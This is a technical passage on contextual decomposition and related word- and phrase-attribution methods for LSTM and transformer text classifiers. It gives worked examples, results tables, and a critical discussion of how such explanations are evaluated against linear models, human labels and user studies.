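Murdoch and colleagues describe β as the contribution made solely by the phrase, but in the example it differs from the effect of "worth" in isolation, its effect in context, and its Shapley value for the whole network. On its own, "worth" would produce a logit of 1.52, about twice its CD score. Its effect in context is −0.23. The Shapley value is the average of those two effects, about 0.65.

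The context affects β even though CD sends every product involving the context to the remainder. The averaging makes a word's share of the new content depend on the words before it. The share of "worth" is 0.482 after "not", but would be tanh(1) = 0.762 after a word that left nothing behind. The output gate also lets the context affect β, because CD does not split this gate and any word can change it. Saphra and Lopez warn that, in their language model, changing words outside the phrase can change the part that supposedly belongs to the phrase alone. Comparing the scores of one word in two sentences is therefore risky, because a difference may come from the surrounding words.

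The rules can also reduce the credit given to phrases early in a text. Suppose the forget gate stays at 0.9 while the network reads five more words, with the bias contributing 0.731 and words outside the phrase contributing 0.169. The network keeps 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of what the phrase put into its memory, but β keeps only 0.731⁵, or 21 per cent, apart from what the phrase adds through other routes. CD assigns the difference to the remainder because the other words' contribution to the gate preserved that part of the memory.

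Jumelet and colleagues raise a related objection from their work on grammar. In a sentence such as "The boys near the car greet", the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when the network needs that information. A rule that discards every product with later words loses part of the subject's contribution, so they changed the rule.

The decomposition is still arithmetically correct. It follows a stated convention about interactions, and other conventions would also give parts that add up to the logit. Experiments are needed to determine whether this convention gives useful scores.

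### Agreement with a simpler model

Murdoch and colleagues trained two LSTMs to tell positive from negative reviews. The first, trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), had 168 units and an accuracy of 87.2 per cent. The second, trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews, had an accuracy of 95.4 per cent. Yelp reviews average 160 words, but to save computation they scored only a random sample of those with at most 40 words.

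Murdoch and his coauthors compared CD with four other methods. Leave-one-out replaced a word's vector with zeros. Integrated gradients used a row of full stops as the starting point of its path to the real text. Gradient times input multiplied each word's vector by the output's sensitivity to it. Cell decomposition, a forerunner of CD by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam, split the LSTM's output into one term per word.

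For the first test, they trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, on each dataset and measured the correlation between its word coefficients and the LSTM's word scores. The second test, on SST only, measured how well the scores separated positive from negative phrases in reviews of the opposite sentiment. In both tests, a higher result is supposed to be better, and the maximum is 1.

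| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, Yelp | Separation of phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

CD had the highest correlation on SST, though integrated gradients came close. On Yelp, cell decomposition did better. The researchers rescaled the integrated-gradients scores for each review and left out about 6 per cent of the Yelp texts, for which the method gave unusable numbers.

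Murdoch and colleagues justify the comparison by noting that people generally treat the coefficients of an accurate logistic regression as a gold standard for interpretability. But those coefficients describe the logistic regression, so a method that ignored the LSTM and copied them would have a correlation of 1. Arras, Osman and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "not adequate" because the linear model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. The SST network was 4 percentage points more accurate than the linear model, so the two can't have made the same decision on every example.

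The correlation is still useful as a rough check. Two accurate classifiers trained on the same reviews should both have learned that "awful" suggests a negative review, so there would be reason to doubt a method that found no trace of this in the LSTM. But the correlation can't show which of the methods scoring 0.758 and 0.724 is better, or that leave-one-out is wrong because it scores 0.510. A word's leave-one-out score depends on the rest of the review, while its coefficient doesn't, so accurate leave-one-out scores may well correlate poorly with the coefficients.

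*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) gives an idea of how much context matters to such networks. Its best model on Yelp reviews was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The GRU classified 95.8 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 93.6 per cent for a linear model without context. Shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 points. Most reviews contain enough clearly positive or negative words for either kind of model to classify them correctly. A correlation over all words is therefore weak evidence about the cases for which Murdoch and colleagues designed CD, where one word changes the effect of another.

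### Phrases that oppose the whole

The other experiments cover those cases. In "used to be my favorite", only CD gave "my favorite" a positive score, and it also scored "used to be" as strongly negative. In the logistic regression, "favorite" has a higher coefficient than about 93 per cent of words.

To see whether this was typical, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for phrases of up to five words that were strongly positive or negative but contained a strong subphrase of the opposite sentiment. They identified these phrases with a logistic regression that had coefficients for short word sequences. CD gave positive and negative subphrases clearly different scores, while the other four methods gave them nearly identical score distributions.

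The separation figures in the table come from longer phrases. SST has human sentiment labels for each review and for the phrases within it. The researchers chose phrases that made up between one and two thirds of a review and had the opposite label to the whole review. In one such review, the writer finds it easy to love the actress Robin Tunney but increasingly hard to understand her choices. The researchers argued that a good method should score the first half as positive even though the review is negative.

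The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the separation between the scores of negative and positive phrases. It is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share of negative phrases that score below the threshold and the share of positive phrases that do. The difference was 74 percentage points for contextual decomposition and 58 for leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87 per cent of the positive phrases. Cell decomposition had a separation of 0 because it tended to give the negative phrases higher scores than the positive ones.

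The two SST tests rank the other methods differently. Gradient times input had the lowest correlation with the linear model but the second-best separation, while integrated gradients did well on correlation and badly on separation. CD came first on both tests, which supports it if the tests measure something useful.

Comparisons with the phrase labels and with the linear model's scores both reward plausibility. Arras, Osman and colleagues point out that neither the labels nor the linear model's scores depend on the rest of the sentence. A person who sees only "my favorite" will call it positive, but that label doesn't show whether the LSTM treats the phrase as positive after "used to be".

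Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied a GRU that stored its running prediction as a position along a line in the space of possible states, from negative to positive. Ordinary positive and negative words moved the state along this line. "Not" moved it off the line, to a region where the network responded differently to the words that followed. In a test with 100 positive and 100 negative words, positive words after "not" moved the prediction less towards positive than usual, or even towards negative, and negative words moved it towards positive. "Extremely" strengthened the effect of both kinds of word.

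The state drifted back to the line over the next 5 to 10 words, and the effect of "not" faded with it. When the researchers removed the component of the state that lay off the line at every step, the network stopped handling context properly but continued to add up the sentiment of individual words. This is stronger evidence than the geometry alone because it shows that the network used that component. They found similar behaviour in an LSTM.

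In a network of this kind, a positive word after "not" need not have a positive effect at any point, because "not" has already changed how the network processes the next word. The researchers didn't test "used to be", and Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM may have worked differently. But the positive score for "my favorite" can't show that the LSTM treated those words as positive in that sentence.

CD's rules also make such a score likely. The influence of "used to be" on how the network processes "favorite" consists of products between the two, and CD assigns all of these to the remainder. The score left for "favorite" will usually have the same sign as it does elsewhere. In the example above, "worth" received +0.75 although its presence made the output more negative. CD's separation of 0.74 and leave-one-out's 0.58 therefore differ partly because CD excludes these interactions from a word's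 score and leave-one-out includes them.

A reader may still find CD's scores easier to use than a single effect of removal, because they describe the review as a positive piece, a negative piece and whatever results from combining them. Arras and colleagues later tested CD without human labels. It did about as well as occlusion at finding the words whose deletion changed the decision (reported again in Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*), but it failed on a simple subtraction task with a known answer.

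### Negation scores

Because CD sends the interactions between a phrase and its context to the remainder, the scores of two neighbouring parts usually don't add up to the score of the phrase they form. Murdoch and colleagues use the difference to measure negation:

negation score = score(whole phrase) − score(negation) − score(negated part)

In the one-unit example, "not worth" is the whole text and scores −1.96. "Worth" scores 0.75, and the same calculation for "not" gives −1.85. The negation score is −1.96 + 1.85 − 0.75 = −0.86, so the phrase's score is more negative than the sum of the two words' scores.

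To test this on real phrases, the researchers searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation and continued with something positive or negative. The 11 negating words included "not", "never", "lacks" and "nobody". Some of the phrases were positive overall, such as "isn't a bad film", and others were negative, such as "isn't very interesting". CD's negation scores clearly separated the two groups, placing them at opposite edges of the distribution of all interaction scores for short phrases. Leave-one-out's scores for the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero. The other three methods can't produce negation scores, because they score a phrase by adding up the scores of its words.

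If all three scores come from occlusion, the formula gives the second difference with its sign reversed. The logits in the example have a second difference of about −1.7, so leave-one-out's negation score for "not worth" is about +1.7, while CD's is −0.86. Reading the two scores in the same way would lead to opposite conclusions. The reversed sign doesn't explain the overlap around zero, but the overlap suggests that leave-one-out found little interaction in many of the phrases.

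This experiment is more informative about the network than the earlier ones. A linear model has no interactions, so copying its coefficients would give every phrase a negation score of zero. A consistent difference between "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting" means the LSTM combined the words in different ways. But the researchers again took the correct answers from human labels, and they drew the phrases from the training set, where the network may have done better than on new text.

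The human label for a negated phrase is a fair standard only if the network handles that negation correctly, and some networks don't. Arras, Osman and colleagues examined a bidirectional LSTM trained on the five-grade version of SST. They combined a list of negations with the 50 words that the network rated most clearly positive, and then with the 50 it rated most clearly negative:

| Network's grade for the two-word phrase | Negation + positive word | Negation + negative word |
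|---|---|---|
| Positive | 14% | 0% |
| Neutral | 26% | 1% |
| Negative or very negative | 60% | 99% |

The network usually turned a positive word negative after a negation, but almost never turned a negative word positive. An accurate explanation of this network should show that it gets phrases like "not bad" wrong. That explanation would score poorly on Murdoch and colleagues' test, because the human label for such a phrase is positive. A fairer test would first check how the network responds to each phrase, as Delaunay did by counting only the cases in which a model had followed the planted rule.

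Saphra and Lopez compared CD's interactions with something other than sentiment labels. They kept the relevant part as a vector instead of converting it into logits, and measured the interaction between two sets of words, A and B, as

‖β(A and B) − β(A) − β(B)‖ / ‖β(A and B)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. For "not" and "worth" in the example, this is 0.86/1.96, or 0.44. They applied it to a language model that had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. Words that were close together in a sentence's grammatical structure interacted more strongly than words that were further apart, and this held broadly when the researchers compared only pairs with the same number of words between them.

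Nobody had labelled the interactions, and CD's rules contain no information about grammar, so the pattern is unlikely to come from the way CD divides credit alone. But the pattern is an average over many pairs, so it gives little evidence that any single score is accurate. Saphra and Lopez say that the misallocation of credit between a phrase and its interactions is a crucial issue for their measure, which is built from those interactions.

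Murdoch and colleagues also used the relevant part as a vector, averaging it over all occurrences of a word or two-part phrase and looking for the nearest neighbours. "Not entertaining" was close to "not funny" and "not engaging", and "not bad" was close to "never dull". The vectors grouped negated phrases by their combined meaning rather than by the negated word, which fits the claim that the network had learned to negate. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

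## Later rules for contextual decomposition, and phrase trees

Contextual decomposition (CD) needs a rule for dividing credit when the contributions of a phrase and its context are multiplied together. Murdoch and colleagues assigned all such products to the remainder. In their generalised version, Jumelet and colleagues let the researcher list the kinds of product that count towards the phrase, and they call this list an interaction set.

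Their main interaction set separates content from gating. If the phrase supplies the content and other words help to open the gate, the phrase gets the product. If other words supply the content and the phrase helps to open the gate, the remainder gets it. In the earlier notation for the LSTM, the phrase's part of the memory becomes

β^c_t = f_t × β^c_(t−1) + i_t × g_P + i_P × g_b

plus i_b × g_b if the current word belongs to the phrase. The whole forget gate f_t now multiplies the phrase's old contribution, so this credit fades only as fast as the network's memory does. In the earlier example, with five more words and a forget gate of 0.9, the phrase keeps 59 per cent of its contribution instead of 21 per cent.

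The one-unit network that reads "not worth" shows how much the choice matters. Three interaction sets give "worth" three different scores:

| Products that count towards "worth" | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|
| Only those that don't involve "not" (the 2018 rule) | +0.75 |
| Also content from "worth" that "not" helps to gate (Jumelet and colleagues' main set) | +0.53 |
| Also content from "not" that "worth" helps to gate | −0.11 |

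The logit is −1.96 in every row, and the remainder makes up the difference.

### Default number and gender in a language model

Jumelet and colleagues applied their method to a language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units each, trained on Wikipedia. After "The boys near the car", the model should give a higher probability to "greet" than to "greets" because the subject is plural, even though the noun just before the verb is singular.

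The researchers checked which verb form had the higher score when they counted only part of each logit. They looked at the subject's part, at the part due to the network's bias terms, and at the subject's part without any products involving a bias. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct form scored higher:

| Sentence | Whole model | Subject | Biases | Subject without biases |
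|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, simple sentence | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Plural subject, simple sentence | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Singular subject, plural noun before the verb | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural subject, singular noun before the verb | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |

The biases mostly favour the singular form whatever the subject is, while a plural subject's own part always favours the plural. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the singular is the model's default and that it needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural verb. The default doesn't simply follow word frequency, because the plural forms were over five times as common in the training text. (A form such as "greet" is also the infinitive, so many of those occurrences may not have been plural verbs.)

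They call this procedure pruning, but they ran the complete sentence through the intact network and then ignored part of the sum. The results therefore depend on how CD divides the sum, including the order in which it adds the biases. In their first calculations, they always added the bias first, as Murdoch and colleagues had done. For simple sentences with a singular subject, the subject's part without biases then favoured the correct verb only 7.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69.7 per cent when they averaged over all orders. Plural subjects favoured the correct verb more often with both methods (65.7 and 100 per cent), so the researchers kept their conclusion.

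Their study of pronouns found a male default. They used sentences such as "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him" and compared the model's scores for "he" and "she" at the pronoun's position. The part of the score due to the biases was higher for "he" in every sentence, even when both people were women. When both people were described by unambiguously female words, those words outweighed this effect, and the full score was higher for "he" in only 1.2 per cent of cases. When both had stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse or housekeeper, it was higher for "he" in 84.6 per cent.

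That last figure comes from the model's ordinary output, so it supports the male default regardless of how credit is divided. The decomposition suggests that part of the default is in the final layer, whose bias is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she".

### Phrases whose contributions don't separate

The choice of interaction set also affects Saphra and Lopez's measure of how inseparable the contributions of two phrases are. Under the 2018 rule, the interaction between "not" and "worth" is 0.44. Under Jumelet and colleagues' main set, "not" scores −2.49 and "worth" scores 0.53. These add up to −1.96, the score of the whole phrase, so the interaction is 0. The network still processes "worth" differently after "not", but the rule divides that effect between the two words' scores.

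Saphra and Lopez warn that even with a fixed interaction set, some of the context's influence gets into the relevant part. To test the measure on a pattern they had designed, they trained LSTMs on an artificial language of a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. The text included 1,000 instances of the pattern, which was similar to "either … or" and consisted of an opening symbol, a span of fixed length and a closing symbol. In one version, each span also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere in the text, so the network could memorise it. In the other, the spans appeared only inside the pattern.

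Networks trained with familiar spans learned sooner to predict the closing symbol. But when the researchers put random tokens between the two symbols, these networks no longer predicted it, so they had not learned to use the opening symbol independently of the span. The measured interaction between the opening symbol and the span was also much higher in these networks. This supports the measure better than its match with English grammar does, because replacing the span is an intervention that visibly changes the output.

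With random spans, the opening symbol's relevant part still predicted the closing symbol on its own, although the complete network did not. Saphra and Lopez take this to mean that the network had learned the rule but interactions with the span interfered. It could also mean that the relevant part describes a prediction the network never makes.

### Rules for linear, ReLU and pooling layers

The original 2018 rules cover only the operations inside an LSTM. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) adds rules for other common layers and uses the resulting scores to build a tree of phrases. This method is called agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD).

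A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias b. The matrix acts on the two parts separately, and each part receives a share of the bias in proportion to its absolute size:

β′ = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

If Wβ is 3, Wγ is −1 and b is 0.4, the phrase gets three quarters of the bias. The parts become 3.3 and −0.9, which sum to the layer's output, 2.4. The same rule covers convolutional layers, which apply a small linear layer at many positions.

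A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The rule applies it to the phrase's part alone:

β′ = ReLU(β)

A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest of several values. The rule finds the position where β + γ is largest and passes on β and γ from that position. For linear, ReLU and pooling layers, the remainder γ′ is the layer's output minus β′.

The ReLU rule can give a phrase credit for a unit whose output is 0. If β is 2 and γ is −3, the unit outputs 0, but the phrase gets 2 and the remainder gets −2. If β is −1 and γ is 3, the phrase gets 0 even though it lowers the output from 3 to 2. Averaging over both orders of adding β and γ, as CD does for an LSTM's gates, would give the phrase 1 in the first case and −0.5 in the second.

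Singh and colleagues initially used averaging, but abandoned it because, in a deep image classifier, it produced huge scores in parts of the picture that should not matter. The new rules gave more sensible heat maps for that classifier but made little difference for their smaller networks, including the LSTM for film reviews. They therefore adopted the new rules because the explanations looked more plausible.

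### Merging words into a tree

A 20-word sentence contains 210 phrases of adjacent words, if single words count as phrases. CD can score any of them, but nobody wants to read 210 scores. ACD selects a few and arranges them in a tree, with single words at the bottom and the whole sentence at the top:

1. Compute a CD score for each word and put all the words in a queue, with the score as the priority.
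2. Take the phrases with the highest priority from the queue and add them to the tree. (A cut-off determines how many to take at once.)
3. Extend each of these phrases by one adjacent word on either side. Put the longer phrases in the queue, with the increase in the CD score as the priority.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree includes all the words.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the idea with "not very good". Suppose the scores for "positive" are 1.5 for "good", 0.2 for "very" and −1.0 for "not". "Good" enters the tree first. If "very good" scores 2.6, its priority is 2.6 − 1.5 = 1.1, the highest in the queue, so it is added next. Adding "not" lowers the score to −1.8, which gives a priority of −1.8 − 2.6 = −4.4. The finished tree shows that "very good" is positive and that "not" makes the whole phrase negative.

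Singh and colleagues call this priority an interaction score, but it includes the added word's own score. Of the 1.1 for "very good", 0.2 comes from "very" alone and 0.9 from the combination. If "great" scored 2.0, "fun" 1.5 and "great fun" 3.5, adding "fun" would have a priority of 1.5 without any interaction. The tree can therefore join words merely because both have high scores.

Singh and colleagues used a tree to diagnose a mistake by an LSTM that had classified a negative review as positive. The tree contained a positive phrase, "a great ensemble cast", and a longer negative phrase about the cast's failure to lift the film out of the ordinary. The LSTM's output became positive only when the two phrases were joined. They suggest that the network had learned a wrong interaction between the phrases. This hypothesis is useful, but they didn't test it by changing either phrase.

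### The human study

Eleven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class compared ACD with CD, occlusion and integrated gradients. They had to pick the more accurate of two models from explanations of two predictions. Each model was right about one of the two, so the students couldn't just choose the one that got the examples right. For film reviews, the models were an LSTM with 85.8 per cent accuracy and a copy with a quarter of its weights shuffled, which had 79.8 per cent accuracy. Each student made 36 comparisons, three for each method on each of three datasets.

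On film reviews, students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over occlusion and integrated gradients was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. The study therefore doesn't show that the tree helped people judge a text classifier more than CD's scores alone did, though with only 33 answers per method, it could have missed a modest benefit. On photographs, only ACD beat chance, and the p-values for its lead over the other methods were between 0.07 and 0.15.

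The students also ranked the four explanations by how much each made them trust the model. ACD came first on film reviews and photographs, and its lead over every other method was significant (p below 0.005). These rankings measure how persuasive the explanations were. The students saw only correct predictions by the better model, so the rankings can't show whether ACD would have helped them notice a wrong prediction or a bad model.

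The researchers also tested ACD on images of handwritten digits that they had altered slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. ACD added the pixels to the tree in much the same order before and after the change, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.76 across five kinds of alteration. When occlusion supplied the scores instead, the correlations were 0.13 to 0.26. Singh and colleagues see this stability as a sign that ACD captures the essential features of an image and ignores noise. But the noise changed the classifier's answer, so an explanation that stays the same may have missed the reason for that change.

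### Splitting from the top and joining distant words

Errors in early merges affect every larger phrase built from them. HEDGE, the method in Chen, Zheng and Ji's *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), therefore works from the top down. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits a phrase where the interaction between its two sides is weakest. For "a waste of good performance", a bottom-up version of the method joined "waste" and "good" only in the last step, while the top-down version found "waste of good" at an intermediate step. HEDGE scores a phrase by running the classifier with all other words replaced by padding.

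Chen and colleagues compared the methods on an LSTM for film reviews by deleting the 20 per cent of words that each method ranked highest. The average drop in probability was 0.458 for HEDGE, 0.441 for leave-one-out and 0.384 for CD. They also showed nine people the top-scored phrase, of at most five words, from each of 100 longer reviews and asked them to guess the LSTM's prediction. The guesses were right 89 per cent of the time with HEDGE, 82 per cent with leave-one-out and 68 per cent with ACD. ACD's tree gave no advantage over leave-one-out in this comparison, although the deletion test favours methods that remove words and the guessing test favours phrases whose sentiment is obvious.

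Both ACD and HEDGE join only adjacent words. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, object that a transformer can relate any two words directly. In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether a sentence saying that a place "has a" buffet follows from another saying that a buffet is "available". The key words are far apart, so a tree of adjacent words can't join them until it has also included most of the words in between.

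Their method can merge any two groups of words, adjacent or not, and chooses the two whose scores change most when the other is missing. To isolate the effect of the adjacency rule, they also ran a version that merges only neighbouring groups. On both of their datasets, BERT's accuracy fell faster when they removed the words that the unrestricted version ranked highest than when they removed those ranked highest by the restricted one. This suggests that the restricted version misses some of what BERT uses. However, the unrestricted version's tree is harder to read because its phrases are no longer continuous pieces of text.

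### Scores that don't depend on the surrounding words

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, make a more basic objection to CD and ACD. A tree is supposed to show what combining two phrases adds, which requires comparing their joint score with what each phrase contributes on its own. But CD and ACD scores depend on the context, because both CD's averaging and ACD's division of the bias use the irrelevant part γ of the actual sentence.

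They propose that phrase scores should have a property they call context independence. If a phrase p occurs in two texts x and x̃, its score should be the same in both:

score(p, x) = score(p, x̃)

To get such a score, they average the effect of removing the phrase over all texts that contain it. Most longer phrases are too rare for this, so they use a language model trained on the classifier's training data to generate variants of the actual text. They replace only the N words nearest to the phrase, so the score is independent of those words but not of more distant ones.

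Sampling and occlusion (SOC) applies this idea to the classifier's inputs and outputs:

1. Keep the phrase, and let the language model replace the words around it.
2. Run the classifier on the new text and record its logit.
3. Replace the phrase with padding tokens, run the classifier again and subtract the new logit from the first.
4. Repeat this for K samples and average the differences.

As a formula, with x_k as the k-th sampled text, the score is

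score(p) = (1/K) × sum over k of ( z_c(x_k) − z_c(x_k with p padded) )

Substitution methods such as Kim and colleagues' resample the removed word itself, whereas SOC resamples its neighbours. For "worth" in "not worth the time", with one new word on each side, four samples might give these logits for "positive" (all invented):

| Sampled text | With "worth" | With padding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
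| well worth your time | 3.2 | 0.9 | +2.3 |
| really worth the time | 2.6 | 0.5 | +2.1 |
| not worth any time | −2.9 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| is worth the time | 2.3 | 0.3 | +2.0 |

The SOC score is the average, +1.2. Leave-one-out scored "worth" −1.8, because deleting it from the actual review raised the log-odds of "positive" by 1.8.

Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) does the same inside the network. At each activation function, such as a tanh, it replaces CD's average over two orders with an average over sampled contexts:

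β′ = average over samples of ( tanh(h) − tanh(h − β) )

Here h is the total input to the tanh in the sampled text. If the phrase contributes 1 to this input and the other words contribute −2, 0 and 1 in three samples, the phrase's effects on the tanh's output are 0.202, 0.762 and 0.202. The phrase's share is their average, 0.389, regardless of which of these contexts occurs in the actual sentence.

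### What the correlations reward

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on BERT and an LSTM, using 20 samples and replacing 10 nearby words. They measured how well the word scores correlated with the coefficients of a linear model, as Murdoch and colleagues had done. They compared the phrase scores with the human sentiment labels in SST-2. In the table, "Phrase alone" means that the score is the classifier's output when given only the phrase. GradSHAP is a method related to integrated gradients.

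| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| CD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Both new methods did far better than CD, ACD and occlusion on BERT, but their improvement over feeding in the phrase alone was small on the LSTM. Results on Yelp reviews were similar. On BERT, the word correlation was 0.70 for SOC and 0.26 for CD, while on the LSTM, feeding in the phrase alone (0.79) beat SOC (0.77). The third dataset, TACRED, is used to classify how two people or organisations in a sentence are related. SOC reached 0.80 on BERT, slightly above ordinary occlusion at 0.76, and CD had almost no correlation.

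These tests favour context-independent scores, because neither the coefficients nor the human labels depend on the rest of the sentence. A score that averages over contexts should match them better, even if the classifier relies heavily on context. A variant that averaged over real sentences from the corpus had a correlation of 0.91 on the Yelp LSTM, far above SOC. Averaging each method's scores for a word across the SST-2 test set raised CD's word correlation from 0.23 to 0.36 on BERT and from 0.62 to 0.70 on the LSTM. CD was still far behind SOC on BERT, so averaging doesn't explain the whole gap between them.

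Sampling had a clearer advantage in a separate experiment. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the normal examples plus isolated words with reversed labels. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences was unchanged, but the word correlation of the phrase-alone method fell to −0.38. The correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 because these methods tested the words in realistic sentences. HEDGE's phrase scores may have a similar weakness to the phrase-alone method, since they depend on how the classifier treats a phrase surrounded by padding.

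People also ranked the explanations by how much each made them trust the model. SOC ranked significantly higher than ACD and GradSHAP on SST-2, and SCD ranked significantly higher than CD and the phrase-alone method on TACRED. As in Singh and colleagues' study, these rankings measure plausibility.

### Context and the reasons for one prediction

A fully context-independent score can't explain why a classifier treats the same phrase differently in two texts. Suppose a triage note says a patient "denies chest pain". SOC would replace "denies" with words such as "reports" or "has", and "chest pain" might then score highly for "immediate". That score would correctly describe how the classifier usually responds to the phrase. But if the classifier had learned that "denies" negates what follows, the phrase might not have made it any more likely to classify this patient as "immediate", and a nurse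 who asked why it chose that label would get a misleading answer.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their context-independent scores are global explanations, meaning that they describe the model's average behaviour. They argue that these scores can still explain a single prediction when arranged in a tree. At the top of the tree, the phrase is the whole text, so there is no context left to replace and the score is the effect of removing this particular text. Further down, the scores describe the words' usual effect. If "chest pain" scores highly but "denies chest pain" doesn't, the reader can see that combining the words made the difference. The scores for single words would be misleading only if shown without the rest of the tree.

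But a researcher can measure how "not" and "worth" interact in one review without replacing the whole context. The score for "worth" must not depend on "not", but the other words can stay as they are. Jin and colleagues state this weaker requirement first, then extend it to the whole context because their trees combine each phrase with everything around it. The second difference meets the weaker requirement, since it compares the effect of "worth" with and without "not" in the same text. However, the classifier has to score texts with one or both words missing. SOC also leaves a gap, but surrounds it with likely words.

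Context-independent scores are useful for questions about the classifier in general. Jin and colleagues used SCD with ACD's merging procedure to extract patterns from the TACRED model, such as "a sister" followed by a person's name as evidence that two people are siblings. These scores also suit training penalties that discourage a classifier from relying on particular words in any sentence. For a decision about one patient, leave-one-out on the actual note gives a more direct answer, because it keeps "denies" in place when it removes "chest pain".

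## Contextual decomposition of transformers

Transformers exchange information between tokens through attention. The rules of contextual decomposition (CD) for LSTM gates and for linear, ReLU and pooling layers don't cover attention, so computing CD scores for a transformer requires another rule. Researchers have proposed several, and they can give the same word very different scores.

An attention head computes three vectors from each token's hidden state: a query q, a key k and a value v. For token i, it then calculates

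s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum of exp(s_im) over all tokens m)

output_i = sum over j of α_ij × v_j

where d is the length of the key vectors. The output is a weighted average of the value vectors. The attention weights α sum to 1 and determine how much each token counts.

Once earlier layers have mixed the tokens, every query and key contains a relevant part β and an irrelevant part γ. Their product therefore has four terms, two of which involve both the phrase and its context. The softmax then makes every weight depend on all the scores, because raising one weight lowers the others. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that the softmax also gives non-zero outputs when all its inputs are zero. If 40 tokens all have a score of zero, each gets a weight of 1/40, and it isn't obvious which word should get credit for those weights. Finally,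 the weights multiply the values, which produces more mixed terms.

### A recurrent network with one attention head

Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, tested CD on a recurrent network with a single attention head. They chose this network over a transformer because it has an LSTM at its core, which makes it easier to compare with an ordinary LSTM. They trained both kinds of network as language models on Wikipedia text, with separate models for English and Dutch.

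Their rule for the softmax applies it to the relevant part alone and leaves the rest to the remainder:

β′ = softmax(β)

γ′ = softmax(β + γ) − β′

They treated layer normalisation the same way. This operation subtracts a vector's mean and divides the result by its standard deviation, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range. Normalising β separately keeps the context out of the relevant part, but it discards the size of β. For example, if the complete vector is (3, −1) and the phrase contributed only (0.01, −0.01), both normalise to (1, −1), so the entire normalised vector is attributed to the phrase.

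Kersten and colleagues, like Jumelet and colleagues, tested verb agreement in sentences such as "The boys greet". They measured the percentage of sentences in which the subject's CD score was higher for the correct verb form than for the wrong one. The table shows this percentage for the English networks, next to the percentage of sentences in which the network's output ranked the correct form higher.

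| Sentence | Attention: network correct | Attention: subject's score correct | LSTM: network correct | LSTM: subject's score correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, simple sentence | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| Plural subject, simple sentence | 99.3 | 11.7 | 96.3 | 35.7 |
| Plural subject, singular noun before the verb | 82.5 | 8.8 | 93.3 | 54.6 |

In "The boys greet", only "boys" shows that the verb must be plural. The attention network nearly always got such sentences right, so it must have used that word. Yet the word's score favoured the singular form 88 per cent of the time, so its effect must have ended up in the remainder. The Dutch attention network had the same problem in simple sentences (25.9 per cent), but did better in some longer ones.

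Kersten and colleagues noticed that the attention networks seemed to treat the singular as a default, as Jumelet's LSTM had. However, the networks' accuracy showed no such bias, and the researchers left the cause open. The rule for layer normalisation may have contributed, but attention can't be the whole explanation, because the plain LSTM also did badly on simple plural sentences. They suggested trying CD on transformers next.

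### Whole weights or split weights

Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, published the first version of CD-T, short for contextual decomposition for transformers, in July 2024. It keeps the attention weights whole and splits only the value vectors:

β_output,i = sum over j of α_ij × β_value,j

γ_output,i = sum over j of α_ij × γ_value,j

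They write that CD would also let them split the weights, but that splitting only the values was easier to implement and gave reliable results.

A later version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, splits the weights too. In Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, the procedure for one head is:

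1. Split every query, key and value into β and γ, sharing out the biases in proportion to the size of the two parts.
2. Multiply the relevant part of the query by the relevant part of the key. The result is the relevant part of the attention score, and the other three products go to the remainder.
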